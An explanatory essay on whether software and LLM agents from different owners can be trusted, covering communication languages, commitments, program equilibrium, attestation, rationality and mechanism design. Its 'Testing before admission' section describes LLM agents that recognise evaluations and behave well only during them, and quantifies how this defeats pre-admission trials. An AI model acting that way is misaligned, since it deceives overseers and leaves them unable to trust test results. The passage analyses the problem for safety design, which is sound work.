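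## Whether an agent can be trusted by looking inside it

A company negotiating a refund with a customer's agent might want to inspect the agent first. Inspection would help only if the company could read the program, be sure the agent is running it, and predict from it what the agent will do. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a courier firm can publish the code for an honest agent but run a different program. It can also prove which program it runs even when nobody, including the firm, can predict what that program will do.

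### Messages defined by the sender's beliefs

An *agent communication language* is a standard set of message types, such as telling, asking and requesting, for agents from different makers. The designers of the first such languages made the sender's internal state part of what a message meant. KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, came out of a research effort that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started around 1990. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives the conditions for its message "tell". Before agent A tells agent B that X is true, A must believe X and know that B wants to know about it. Afterwards, B knows that A believes X. A KQML agent therefore cannot volunteer information, and Labrou and colleagues suggest adding a message called "proactive-tell" to allow this.

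The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body, published a rival language later in the decade. FIPA (2002) defines the message "inform" with a formula. Agent i may inform agent j of a statement φ only if

B<sub>i</sub>φ ∧ ¬B<sub>i</sub>(Bif<sub>j</sub>φ ∨ Uif<sub>j</sub>φ)

Here B<sub>i</sub>φ means that i believes φ. The rest means that i does not think j already has a view on φ, whether a firm belief (Bif) or only a leaning (Uif). Agent i must also intend j to come to believe φ. According to the standard, whether j does so depends on how much j trusts i's sincerity and reliability. A footnote to two related messages says that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but that such cases are outside the standard's scope.

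This seems an odd thing to leave out of a language for agents with different owners, but the idea came from systems where nobody had a reason to lie. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* traces it partly to programs that helped a person search a database or book a train ticket, and partly to expert systems that their own designers had linked together. A user gains nothing by misleading a booking program about where they want to go. A developer who writes all the agents can make sure each sends "inform" only when its internal state meets the conditions.

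### What an outsider can check

In the late 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that these definitions do not suit agents built by different people, because no uniform way exists to determine what such agents believe or intend. A program may have no list labelled "beliefs", and even two programs with identical lists can act differently because the rest of their code differs. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic Issues in the Verification of Agent Communication Languages*, turned this objection into a test: a language is verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it.

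Access to an agent's code is not enough to solve the problem. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, noted that nobody knew how to attribute beliefs and intentions of FIPA's kind to an arbitrary program. He proposed replacing belief with a notion of knowledge defined only in terms of the program's states. An agent knows φ if φ is true in every state the system can reach in which the agent has the same memory and is at the same point in its program. Suppose a sensor's memory contains "vehicle in sector 4", but the system can also reach a state in which the sensor's memory and place in its program are the same and the sector is empty. The sensor then does not know that a vehicle is there, and it would break the rule by sending "inform". Under this definition, checking an agent becomes ordinary program verification. However, the checker needs the programs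 of all the agents, because together they determine which states the system can reach, and the operator of an open marketplace has none of them.

Singh proposed defining messages by public *commitments* instead. *Multiagent Systems* writes a commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that agent x owes it to agent y to bring about u if r becomes true. A merchant's agent makes such a commitment when it tells a customer's agent, "Pay $12 and the book will arrive by Wednesday."

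| | Meaning taken from the sender's beliefs | Meaning taken from a public commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The message | The merchant believes this and wants the customer to believe it | C(merchant, customer, $12 paid, book delivered by Wednesday) |
| The customer pays | Nothing changes | The merchant now owes delivery without further conditions |
| Thursday comes without a book | The merchant broke the rule only if it did not believe what it sent | The merchant broke the commitment |
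| Evidence needed | The merchant's internal records | The message, the payment and the missing delivery |

When the book fails to arrive, the merchant may have been sincerely wrong, lied, or been unsure and given a firm date to get the sale. The customer sees the same thing in all three cases. *Multiagent Systems* notes that a court can sometimes order an audit of the merchant's databases, but this is far from normal in business. The customer can hold the merchant to its commitment without knowing which case applies.

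The designer has to decide which commitment each message creates, because similar messages can create different ones. A shop that quotes a price for a book is offering to sell at that price, whereas a broker who quotes a share price is only reporting the last trade. The designer can also specify what follows a breach, such as a discount on the next purchase. If that promise is broken too, the surrounding institution has to intervene, as when eBay suspends a bidder who doesn't pay.

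Commitments can cover only what somebody can observe, so a promise by the battery-saving sensor to "estimate honestly" would be as hard to check as before. The manager can instead ask for a promise about results, such as a promise to report every vehicle that crosses a certain bridge, if a second sensor also watches the bridge. The sender is then responsible even for honest mistakes. A merchant who trusted an unreliable carrier is in breach just like one who lied, so careful merchants will promise later dates or charge for the risk. This drawback seems acceptable because people can enforce the rule. *Multiagent Systems* says that the belief-based definitions lend FIPA's standard "a veneer of rigor" and that nobody uses them in working systems.

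### Agents that stay closed by design

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 as a common way for agents from different vendors to work together, is built on the assumption that agents cannot see inside each other. One goal in Google's specification is for agents to exchange information "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees the protocol, an agent sees the other agent's *Agent Card*, which gives its identity, abilities, address and login method; each *task*, with its identifier and current state; the *messages* they exchange; and the *artifacts* a task produces. The other agent's model, tools, memory and plan stay hidden.

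If the two courier firms used A2A, firm A's agent would fetch the card of firm B's agent, see that it offers deliveries, and send a message that opens a task. It would then follow the task's state until the parcel arrived or the task failed. A would not learn from this exchange how B decided, or at what price B would have refused.

Agents that hide their internal workings are easier to connect, because each firm can change its agent's model or planning method without telling anyone. Hiding them also protects owners from each other. For example, a seller's agent that revealed its instructions would reveal the lowest price it may accept.

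The protocol gives no assurance about behaviour to make up for what it hides. Version 1.0 introduced signed cards, which make agents harder to impersonate, but a signature shows only who issued a card, not whether the agent does what the card claims. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, observe that A2A specifies how agents find each other and pass messages, but nothing in it makes a negotiation efficient or hard to manipulate. They count more than 150 organisations that have adopted it. They propose software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivery, which leaves both agents closed to inspection.

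### Programs that read each other

Closed agents also miss a chance to cooperate. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that players who would betray each other in an ordinary one-off game can cooperate if their programs can read each other's code.

Suppose the two courier firms will meet on one morning only. Each firm gives a neutral computer a program that will choose "carry" or "refuse" on its behalf. The computer lets each program read the other's text, then runs both. Firm A submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, carry. Otherwise, refuse." Firm B submits the same text. The texts match, so both vans carry and each firm gets 2. If A submits anything else, the texts differ and B's program refuses, so A gets 0 by refusing or −1 by carrying. Neither firm gains by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz called this a *program equilibrium*. A gains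 nothing by cheating because changing its program also changes B's action, whereas in the original game A could refuse without affecting what B did.

Tennenholtz proved more generally that any outcome the game allows can result from some program equilibrium if it gives each firm at least 0, the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by refusing. In one such equilibrium, A always carries and B carries half the time, which gives A an average of 0.5 and B 2.5. Two programs that always refuse are also in equilibrium. The firms therefore still have to agree on which programs to submit, and B may hold out for the pair that favours it.

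The identical-text program is also brittle, because a single extra space in one copy makes both vans refuse. Programmers working separately at two firms will practically never write the same text, even if both want to cooperate. They would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which brings them close to having a common designer.

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues published a repair in 2014, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and refuses otherwise. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two such programs will cooperate rather than get stuck waiting for each other. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be "both programs carry". If S is provable, both searches succeed and both programs carry, which makes S true.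 The system can prove this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. Both programs find the proof and carry, even if their code differs. A program that always refuses gains nothing from such a partner, because no proof exists that it will carry. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited time to search.

Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 repair uses simulation. With a small probability, say 5%, the program carries without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 5% chance, which ends the chain of simulations after 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain always carries, and each level above copies it, so both vans carry. Against a program that always refuses, the simulating program carries 5% of the time and loses 0.05 on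 average.

These results are the strongest case for opening agents to inspection, and they are correct under their assumptions. The programs must be short, and a rival must be able to reason about them or run them. Their owners must also have nothing in the code to hide. This is easy for the couriers, who both already know the table of gains, but hard for firms whose programs contain their costs. Finally, the neutral computer must run the programs that the firms submitted.

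### Proving which program ran

When each firm runs its agent on its own machine, there is no neutral computer, but *hardware attestation* is a partial substitute. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. As the program loads, the processor computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the program changes, and signs it with a secret key tied to the chip. Firm B compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read and checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If both checks pass, B has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded that code.

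B now has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's resistance to tampering. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such chips more than once, and an owner with physical access to the machine has a good opportunity to do the same.

A *cryptographic proof of computation* needs no special chip. The firm publishes a fingerprint of its program in advance, then supplies with each answer a proof that it came from running that program on a given input. Others can check the proof much faster than they could rerun the program. A *zero-knowledge* version reveals nothing else, so the program can stay secret. Producing the proof takes the most computation. The 2024 paper *zkLLM*, which describes such a system for language models, reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes.

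Either method can establish which program ran, but as with auctions on trusted hardware, the owner can still feed that program false inputs, such as a wrong position for a sensor.

Knowing which program an agent runs also doesn't settle what it will do next. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever take a given action. An operator can still insist on programs that are simple enough to analyse or that come with a proof of the property in question. A fifty-line bidding program may well meet this requirement. Attestation can reliably show the other side which large language model an agent runs, but nobody knows how to analyse the model's billions of parameters in this way.

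### Reading a language model

Reading an LLM agent would mean reading its model, its instructions and whatever it has taken in since it started. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that this would not be enough. They consider the objection that, when one agent delegates work to others, better technology could make the workers fully observable. They reply that models hold information and compute in internal representations whose meaning nobody can simply read off, and that some newer designs move even the step-by-step reasoning from words into such representations. So even if a supervisor could observe internal states, "this would not ensure reliable inference of agent intent".

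The reasoning a model writes down is only a partial substitute for looking inside it. Rauba and colleagues note that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and that a supervisor usually sees an explanation written afterwards. A human who checks every step may also spend longer than the task would have taken. A supervising model can take in only so much text at once, and the records of many agents soon exceed that limit.

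The position paper reports no new experiments. It makes the modest claim that inspection would not *ensure* a reliable answer, which current evidence supports, but inspection may still be useful. Among the works it cites, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) describe a robust way to detect lies from a model's internal activity, while DeLeeuw and colleagues (2025) find that current safety tools miss strategic lying. A detector that catches most lies would be useful to a company checking its own agents. It would be less useful against an outside owner who can get hold of it, because that owner can try models and instructions until some combination gets past it.

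Inspecting an agent also requires access to its internal states. An owner who rents a model usually cannot see them, and the other side in a negotiation certainly can't. The model's developer could run the detector for both of them, but then both have to trust the developer.

Much of what an LLM agent is trying to do comes from its instructions, so someone who knows only the model knows the agent's general tendencies but not its current aim. It is also unclear whether "intent" refers to anything definite inside a model. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "negotiating" for patterns in what agents produce, and say they do not mean to imply human-like understanding or intent. Wooldridge had the same trouble in 1999 with far simpler programs.

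### Testing before admission

Instead of inspecting an agent's internals, an operator could test it with trial trades before letting it into the market. This works to the extent that the agent behaves in the trials as it will afterwards. In 2015, regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled emissions only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may detect a trial from invented company names or suspiciously tidy figures without anyone having programmed it to do so.

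Rauba and colleagues describe agents that try to infer whether they are being evaluated or used for real, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. They compare this to *adverse selection*, the economists' term for when one side hides its type before a contract begins, as a seller might hide that a used car is defective. An agent that behaves well until it has gained trust and access, then misuses them, passes the kind of test an operator would give before admitting it.

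Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an agent would cheat in one real trade out of five, and the operator runs 100 trials. If the agent cannot tell trials from real trades, its chance of getting through without cheating once is 0.8<sup>100</sup>, or about two in ten billion. If it recognises 95% of the trials and behaves well in those, it cheats in only 1% of trials, and its chance of a clean record is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, about 37%. A thousand trials would cut that to roughly one in 23,000, so extra testing helps as long as some trials escape recognition. If the agent recognises all of them, no number is enough. (An agent that took every real trade for a test as well would behave well everywhere. The damage comes from telling the two apart.)

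Tests can also mislead because language models, as Reid and colleagues warn, are sensitive to small changes in a prompt's wording. An agent may act differently because a real customer phrases a request in a way that the trials did not include.

The owner might also change the agent's instructions after it passes the test. Attestation helps because the operator can record a fingerprint of the model and instructions it tested and admit only agents that attest the same fingerprint. But many agents keep notes on past dealings and consult them later. If the fingerprint covers the notes, it changes after every trade and the test result no longer applies. If the fingerprint leaves out the notes, the owner can change the agent's behaviour by editing them.

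After admitting an agent, an operator can mix unannounced trials in with its real trades, using real goods and payments so that the agent has little to distinguish them by. These trials cost more than a rehearsal, and they catch an agent only once it is inside the market, so its owner needs to have something to lose by then, such as a deposit.

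## What it means to assume that agents are rational

An operator can rarely learn enough from inspection and trials to predict what an unknown agent will do once money is at stake, so the operator has to assume something about it. Where nobody can count on honesty or help, Durfee and Rosenschein assume that an agent always tries to get as much benefit for itself as it can. They add that little follows from this about groups of such agents in general. More follows under particular conditions, which can concern the payoffs, what the agents know about one another, or their surroundings, such as how easily lies are detected.

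### Expected utility

An agent is *rational* if it chooses, from the actions open to it, one with the highest expected utility given its beliefs. To find the expected utility of an action a, list the states s that the world might be in, and weight the utility of taking a in each state by the probability p(s) that the agent gives to that state:

EU(a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> p(s) · u(a, s)

Suppose firm A's van can take the ring road, which takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, or drive through town, which always takes 35. The agent's goal is the shortest trip, so its utility is minus the number of minutes. If it gives a jam a probability of 25%, the ring road takes 30 minutes on average, and the agent chooses it. At 50% the average is 40 minutes, and the agent goes through town. If the firm cares only about arriving within 45 minutes, because the customer cancels otherwise, the agent goes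 through town whenever it gives a jam any probability above zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes this as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside what an agent ought to want and which beliefs are reasonable. A rational agent need not be selfish, because its utility can depend on anything, including what others get. An agent that delivers food for a charity can be as rational as one that trades shares. A rational agent also need not be honest, because it will lie whenever a lie has the highest expected utility.

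Rationality doesn't guarantee good results. Taking the ring road may have been the rational choice even if the van got stuck, and an agent with false beliefs can be rational and still bad at its job. Rationality doesn't always take much intelligence either, though intelligence helps an agent find the best action in more situations. A one-line program that always refuses is rational for a selfish courier on a single morning. Even a very capable model isn't rational if it overlooks its owner's best option.

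### Why rationality alone predicts nothing

Suppose firm A's agent values each unit that firm B gains at w units of its own. If it carries B's parcel, A loses 1 unit and B gains 3, whatever B does, so carrying is rational when 3w > 1, or w > 1/3. A selfish agent has w = 0 and refuses. An agent whose owner has bought both firms has w = 1 and carries the parcel. A malicious agent has a negative w and would refuse even if A lost nothing by carrying. All three agents are rational, so knowing only that an agent is rational is not enough to predict what it will do.

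Any behaviour is rational for some utility function. Driving a van in circles all day is rational if the van's owner wants that. To predict what an agent will do, the system's designer must also assume what the agent's goals are, usually to gain more for its own side. Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004), in *Trust in multi-agent systems*, write that a rational agent maximises utility with respect to the goals its human designers set.

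### Choices that look calculated

The definition mentions beliefs and utilities, which would be little use to a designer who had to find them inside the agent. Economists usually avoid this problem by reading the assumption as a description of choices: the agent acts *as if* it were maximising expected utility. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, gave the example of an expert billiard player. An observer can predict the player's shots by assuming that he knows the formulas for the balls' paths and calculates them instantly. Friedman does not claim, in the passage quoted by Evonomics, that players do this. He is confident in the prediction because he thinks a player who couldn't somehow reach much the same result wouldn't be an expert.

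Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem makes the "as if" reading exact. If an agent's preferences among actions satisfy certain axioms, there are probabilities and utilities for which the agent always prefers the action with the higher expected utility. One axiom rules out circular preferences. If an agent prefers the ring road to the town route, the town route to the river road, and the river road to the ring road, no three numbers can represent its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, so even a sensor whose forty lines of code don't represent probability can satisfy the axioms.

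According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, although in empirical economics some recent writers defend the narrower view that preferences only summarise choices. The difference matters to a designer who changes the rules and wants to know what agents will do in a situation they have never met. A summary of their past choices doesn't settle that. A single past choice is also ambiguous, since an agent that refused a parcel may be selfish or may have believed that the road was flooded.

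The best reason to expect the pattern to continue is pressure from the owner. If an agent earns less than it could under the new rules, its owner has a reason to replace it or change its instructions. This pressure is strong only when the losses are large and easy to see.

### What the designer still has to know

If the designer assumes that an agent is rational, they don't need to know its program, but they do need to know which actions it can take. A designer who overlooks an action, as TCP's designers did with early acknowledgements, may write rules that make that action the agent's best choice.

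The designer must also know the range of preferences that agents might have, though not which agent has which preferences. Dash and colleagues call an agent's private information about its preferences its *type*. If the city auctions the use of a loading bay, a firm's type might be what the bay is worth to it, from 0 to 100 dollars a day. Good rules have to work for every type in the range. They also have to leave each agent at least as well off as if it stayed away, unless somebody can force it to take part.

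Finally, the rewards have to matter to the agent. Auction theory commonly assumes that utility is the value of what the agent gets minus what it pays, so paying a dollar less always increases utility. But if an owner tells a buying agent to get a printer for under $500 and says nothing about saving money, a $50 discount for ordering early may not affect what the agent does. Money would also have meant little to the SETI@home volunteers, who cared about their ranking.

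### What agents must believe about one another

An agent's best action often depends on what the other agents will do, and some rules require it to know much more about them than other rules do. Dash and colleagues compare how much of this knowledge three kinds of equilibrium require, and give an auction as an example of each.

In a *second-price auction*, also called a Vickrey auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a *dominant strategy*, meaning a best response whatever the others do, because the bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price it pays. A bidder can therefore bid well without knowing whether its rivals are rational, careless or broken.

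In an *English auction* the price rises in the open until nobody will go higher. The straightforward strategy is to keep bidding while the asking price is no higher than one's value. If the others do this, an agent can do no better than to do the same, whatever their values are, so straightforward bidding by everyone is an *ex post Nash equilibrium*. But each agent has to expect the others to bid this way. Dash and colleagues imagine a "crazy" bidder that will go to $1 million if the price reaches a particular figure. Say the bay is worth $100 to firm A and the rival's figure is $60. If A raises its bid a dollar at a time, it sets the rival off and loses. It would do better to jump from below $60 to above it. If the rules forbid jumps, straightforward bidding becomes a dominant strategy.

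In a *first-price auction* the bids are secret and the winner pays its own bid. A bidder that bids its true value gains nothing by winning, so it should bid less, and how much less depends on its rivals. Suppose two bidders, A and B, have values that are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and B bids half its value. If A bids b, it wins when B's value is below 2b, which has a probability of 2b. If A's value is v, its expected gain is 2b(v − b), which is largest when b is v/2. A's best response is therefore to bid half its value too. Both bidding half is a *Bayesian-Nash equilibrium*, in which each strategy is best on average, given correct beliefs about how likely the others' types are. With n bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of its value.

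Wrong beliefs can greatly reduce an agent's chance of winning. If A has a value of 0.8 and expects one rival, it bids 0.4. If it actually faces nine rivals, who all bid nine tenths of their values, it wins less than 0.1% of the time. The correct bid of 0.72 would win about 13% of the time.

| Equilibrium | Example | What an agent must believe about the others |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy | Second-price auction | Nothing |
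| Ex post Nash | English auction | That they are rational and play their equilibrium strategies |
| Bayesian-Nash | First-price auction | The same, and how likely each of their possible types is |

In equilibrium, all three auctions give the bay to the firm that values it most and raise the same revenue on average. With the two bidders above, the average price is one third in each. The city therefore loses no revenue on average by choosing the second-price auction, which requires the least of the bidders. This is a strong reason to prefer dominant strategies in an open system, where an agent may not know who else has joined.

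### Trust in an agent and trust in the rules

Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as the belief that another party will do what it says, or return a favour, when it could gain more by not doing so. *Individual-level trust* is what one agent believes about another's honesty or willingness to return favours. *System-level trust* comes from rules that leave agents no better option than trustworthy behaviour.

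An agent can form individual-level trust from its own dealings, if it has enough of them. Ramchurn and colleagues describe simulations by Sen and Dutta in which liars who worked together did well when agents met only a few times and many of the others always helped. In the other conditions tested, agents that returned favours did better. An agent can also ask about another's *reputation*, the view that others have put together from the reports of those who have dealt with it. On eBay in the early 2000s, buyers rated sellers +1 or −1 and the site added up the ratings. If a seller's unhappy customers mostly gave no rating, the seller looked better than it was.

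Witnesses can lie too, for example to discredit a competitor, and cheats can change their names. SPORAS, a reputation system from around 2000, starts newcomers at a low reputation so that a cheat gains nothing by changing names. This also makes others less likely to deal with honest newcomers.

A selfish agent also needs a reason to report at all. Jurca and Faltings proposed that the system buy reports, and pay for one only if it matches the next report about the same agent. Telling the truth is then profitable as long as most of the other witnesses also tell it. The scheme fails if most of them lie or agree in advance on what to report.

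Once an operator collects ratings and pays for them, reputation becomes part of the rules. Ramchurn and colleagues count such schemes as system-level trust, along with protocols in which agents gain nothing by lying and checks on new entrants, such as references from a trusted third party. By their definition, trust matters when an agent could gain by breaking its word, so rules that remove this gain make it unnecessary to judge the other agents' characters. The firms bidding for the loading bay do not need to judge each other's honesty, though they do have to trust whoever opens the bids. Ramchurn and colleagues see system-level trust and agents' judgements of one another as complementary, because rules cannot always secure good behaviour without some loss of efficiency, and agents then have to rely on those judgements.

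### Hume's knaves

Political writers gave similar advice about people long before anyone designed rules for software. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Hume endorses their maxim that anyone who designs a government should suppose every man to be a knave who pursues only his private interest. The designer should then arrange the checks so that this interest leads each man to serve the public. Otherwise, these writers argue, citizens' only security is the goodwill of their rulers, "that is, we shall have no security at all".

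Hume thought it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and "false in fact", and he gave two reasons for this. People behave worse in a party than in private, because their own side approves of whatever helps it. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest sways most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public.

Friedman's assumption has to fit people's choices at least roughly, while Hume's is a precaution that may be worth taking even if most people are honest. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave* reports that Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan defended Hume's assumption because even a few acts of knavery by politicians can do great harm. BitTyrant showed that open systems have the same problem.

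Hume also relied on some people being honest. He thought the House of Commons could have stripped the Crown of its powers but held back because the Crown had many offices to give to members, and because the honest and disinterested members supported the Crown. If rules made for knaves turned such people into knaves, a government would lose some of the support that Hume was counting on.

### The day-care fines

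The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, which Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, under three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. Twelve weeks later the centres dropped the fine without explanation. These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre each week:

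| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled over three or four weeks, rising at all six centres, and stayed high after the fine ended. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family separately. Lateness rose again under the fine, and this time rose significantly further after it ended. The families who had been late most often at the start increased their lateness the most.

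Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. In one, the parents are perfectly rational and selfish. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they had reason to fear something serious if they overdid it, such as the centre expelling their child. They inferred from the small fine that the manager would do nothing worse, and they still believed this after the fine was removed. In the other, parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot distinguish between the two with their data.

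If the first explanation is right, the assumption of rationality still holds, and the mistake was to overlook what the parents would learn from the fine. If the second is right, the fine changed what the parents wanted, and a designer who treats preferences as fixed will sometimes get the direction of a fine's effect wrong.

### Bowles's argument and the replies

Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, favours the second kind of explanation, while allowing that others are possible. He argues that economists have usually assumed *separability*, meaning that a payment or fine adds to any moral motives people have without changing them. Reviewing 41 experiments, he found that this assumption commonly fails. Incentives strengthened moral motives in a few cases but more often weakened them, an effect researchers call *crowding out*.

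In one of the experiments, Colombian villagers who lived off a forest played a game in which each chose how much to take from a shared forest. For eight rounds they took much less than the amount that would have earned each of them the most. Some groups then faced a limit, with inspections and a fine too small to make obeying it the most profitable choice. They kept close to the limit at first, but by the last three rounds they were taking almost as much as a purely selfish player would. In other groups, members could talk to each other but could not make binding promises. These groups gave up about five times as much income to protect the forest as the groups with the fine did.

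Bowles gives four reasons for crowding out. An incentive can suggest that selfishness is appropriate in the situation, shape what people come to want over the years, take away their sense of acting freely, or reveal what the person who set it thinks of them. The last reason fits an experiment by Fehr and Rockenbach. Investors sent money to a partner, named the amount they wanted back, and could threaten a fine if they got less. The third of investors who chose not to threaten a fine earned 50% more than those who did. The fine did little harm when the investor had asked for an equal split, but much more when the investor had asked for most of the gains.

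Other studies show that the day-care result depends on the details. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, followed the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had drawn up the scheme with a group that included parents, and explained that lateness caused trouble for the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the centres could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had no comparison group and introduced all these measures at once, so nobody can tell which part worked.

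In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task and let them back out at their partner's expense. Penalties payable to the partner made no difference to average performance, but they made people who generally cared about others keep their word less often and selfish people keep it more often. When the money went to the experimenter, so that it no longer looked like compensation for the partner, the people who cared about others kept their word more often. *Fee vs Fine* also found that the same penalty led some people to take more money and others to stop altogether. Paying a fee before taking the money reduced the total taken, while a fine of the same size afterwards had no significant overall effect.

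Bowles would keep incentives, but he wants rules that encourage public spirit as well as use self-interest. He cites an Irish tax on plastic bags that cut their use by 94%. Boston Review's *The Moral Economy*, a review of his later book, objects that citizens appear in the book only as targets of the lawmaker's policies, with no part in making them. The French scheme, which parents helped to write, is a small example of citizens taking part.

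A fine may weaken the goodwill of a program's owner, though a simple bidding program has none to lose. How language models respond to fines is a separate empirical question. If a platform charges a small fee for each false report, owners who had left an honest default program alone may start to see the fee as the price of a false report. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments tested owners of software. The risk seems greatest where a penalty is too small to make cheating unprofitable, as in Haifa and in the Colombian game. Large and certain penalties can work without goodwill, but only for conduct the platform can observe.

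## How rules can give selfish agents reason to behave well

When nobody can check an agent's estimate, a platform cannot fine the agent for dishonesty. But it can sometimes arrange its payments so that an honest estimate earns the agent the most, which makes checking unnecessary. Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrate this with an imaginary telephone system.

### Three carriers bid for a call

At the time, an American household signed up with one long-distance carrier and had to dial extra digits to use another. In the imaginary system, each time somebody dials, a chip in the telephone collects a price per minute from every carrier's computer and gives the call to the lowest bidder. Suppose the lowest price per minute each carrier would accept for a call is 18 cents for MCI, 20 cents for AT&T and 23 cents for Sprint.

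If the phone pays the winner its own bid, MCI has a reason to ask for more than 18. It might guess that nobody else will go below 22, and bid 21. If AT&T bids 20, it gets the call, although MCI could have carried it more cheaply. The carriers also have reason to pay programmers to model their rivals' bidding, and to find out which of their rivals' switching stations are down, though none of this spending makes a call cheaper to carry.

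Now suppose the phone applies the second-price rule to sellers, so that the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Let c be the lowest price a carrier can accept, and m the lowest bid among its rivals. If the carrier wins, it gains m − c, whatever it bid. If it loses, it gains nothing. An honest bid of c is then at least as good as any other:

1. If m is higher than c, an honest bid wins and gains m − c. Any other bid below m gains exactly the same, and a bid above m loses the call.
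2. If m is lower than c, an honest bid loses and gains nothing. Any other bid above m also gains nothing, and a bid below m wins the call at a price that doesn't cover c.
3. If m equals c, the carrier gains nothing whether it wins or loses.

With honest bids, MCI wins and receives 20 cents. If it bid 1 cent instead and somebody else bid 10, it would have to carry the call for 10 cents.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin accept that the caller now pays 20 cents rather than 18, and expect the difference to be small when there are many carriers. But 18 is the wrong comparison, because MCI would bid more than that if it were paid its own bid. If the carriers' costs are independent draws from the same distribution, the caller pays the same on average in equilibrium under both rules, as with the auctions for the loading bay.

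A rule like this suits an open system. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein want rules to be *stable*, meaning that no owner gains by replacing the recommended strategy with another. New agents can then keep arriving without upsetting the system, because it is in each newcomer's interest to follow the recommendation. Social laws do not have to be stable, so an agent might do better by breaking one while the rest obey it (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996, *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*). BitTorrent's recommended strategy wasn't stable either, since BitTyrant outperformed it.

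### Mechanisms and the revelation principle

A *mechanism* is a protocol together with the rule that turns the agents' actions into an outcome and payments. Each agent i has a private type θ<sub>i</sub> and chooses an action x<sub>i</sub> from the set that the protocol allows. The mechanism then selects an outcome a(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>) and charges agent i an amount p<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>), which is negative if the agent receives money. The agent's utility is the value of the outcome to an agent of its type, minus the payment:

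u<sub>i</sub> = v<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>, a) − p<sub>i</sub>

In the telephone system, a carrier's type is the lowest price it can accept, its action is a bid, and the outcome is the choice of carrier. The value v<sub>i</sub> is −c for the carrier that gets the call and 0 for the others. In *mechanism design*, the designer starts with the outcome they want for each combination of types, such as giving the call to the carrier with the lowest cost, and looks for a mechanism with an equilibrium that produces it.

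In a *direct* mechanism, an agent's only action is to report a type, truthfully or not. A direct mechanism is *strategyproof* if reporting the truth is each agent's best action whatever the others do. Write f(θ<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>−i</sub>) for the outcome when i reports θ<sub>i</sub> and the others report θ<sub>−i</sub>. For every agent, every true type θ<sub>i</sub>, every false report θ′<sub>i</sub> and all reports by the others, it must then be the case that

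v<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>, f(θ<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>−i</sub>)) − p<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>−i</sub>) ≥ v<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub>, f(θ′<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>−i</sub>)) − p<sub>i</sub>(θ′<sub>i</sub>, θ<sub>−i</sub>)

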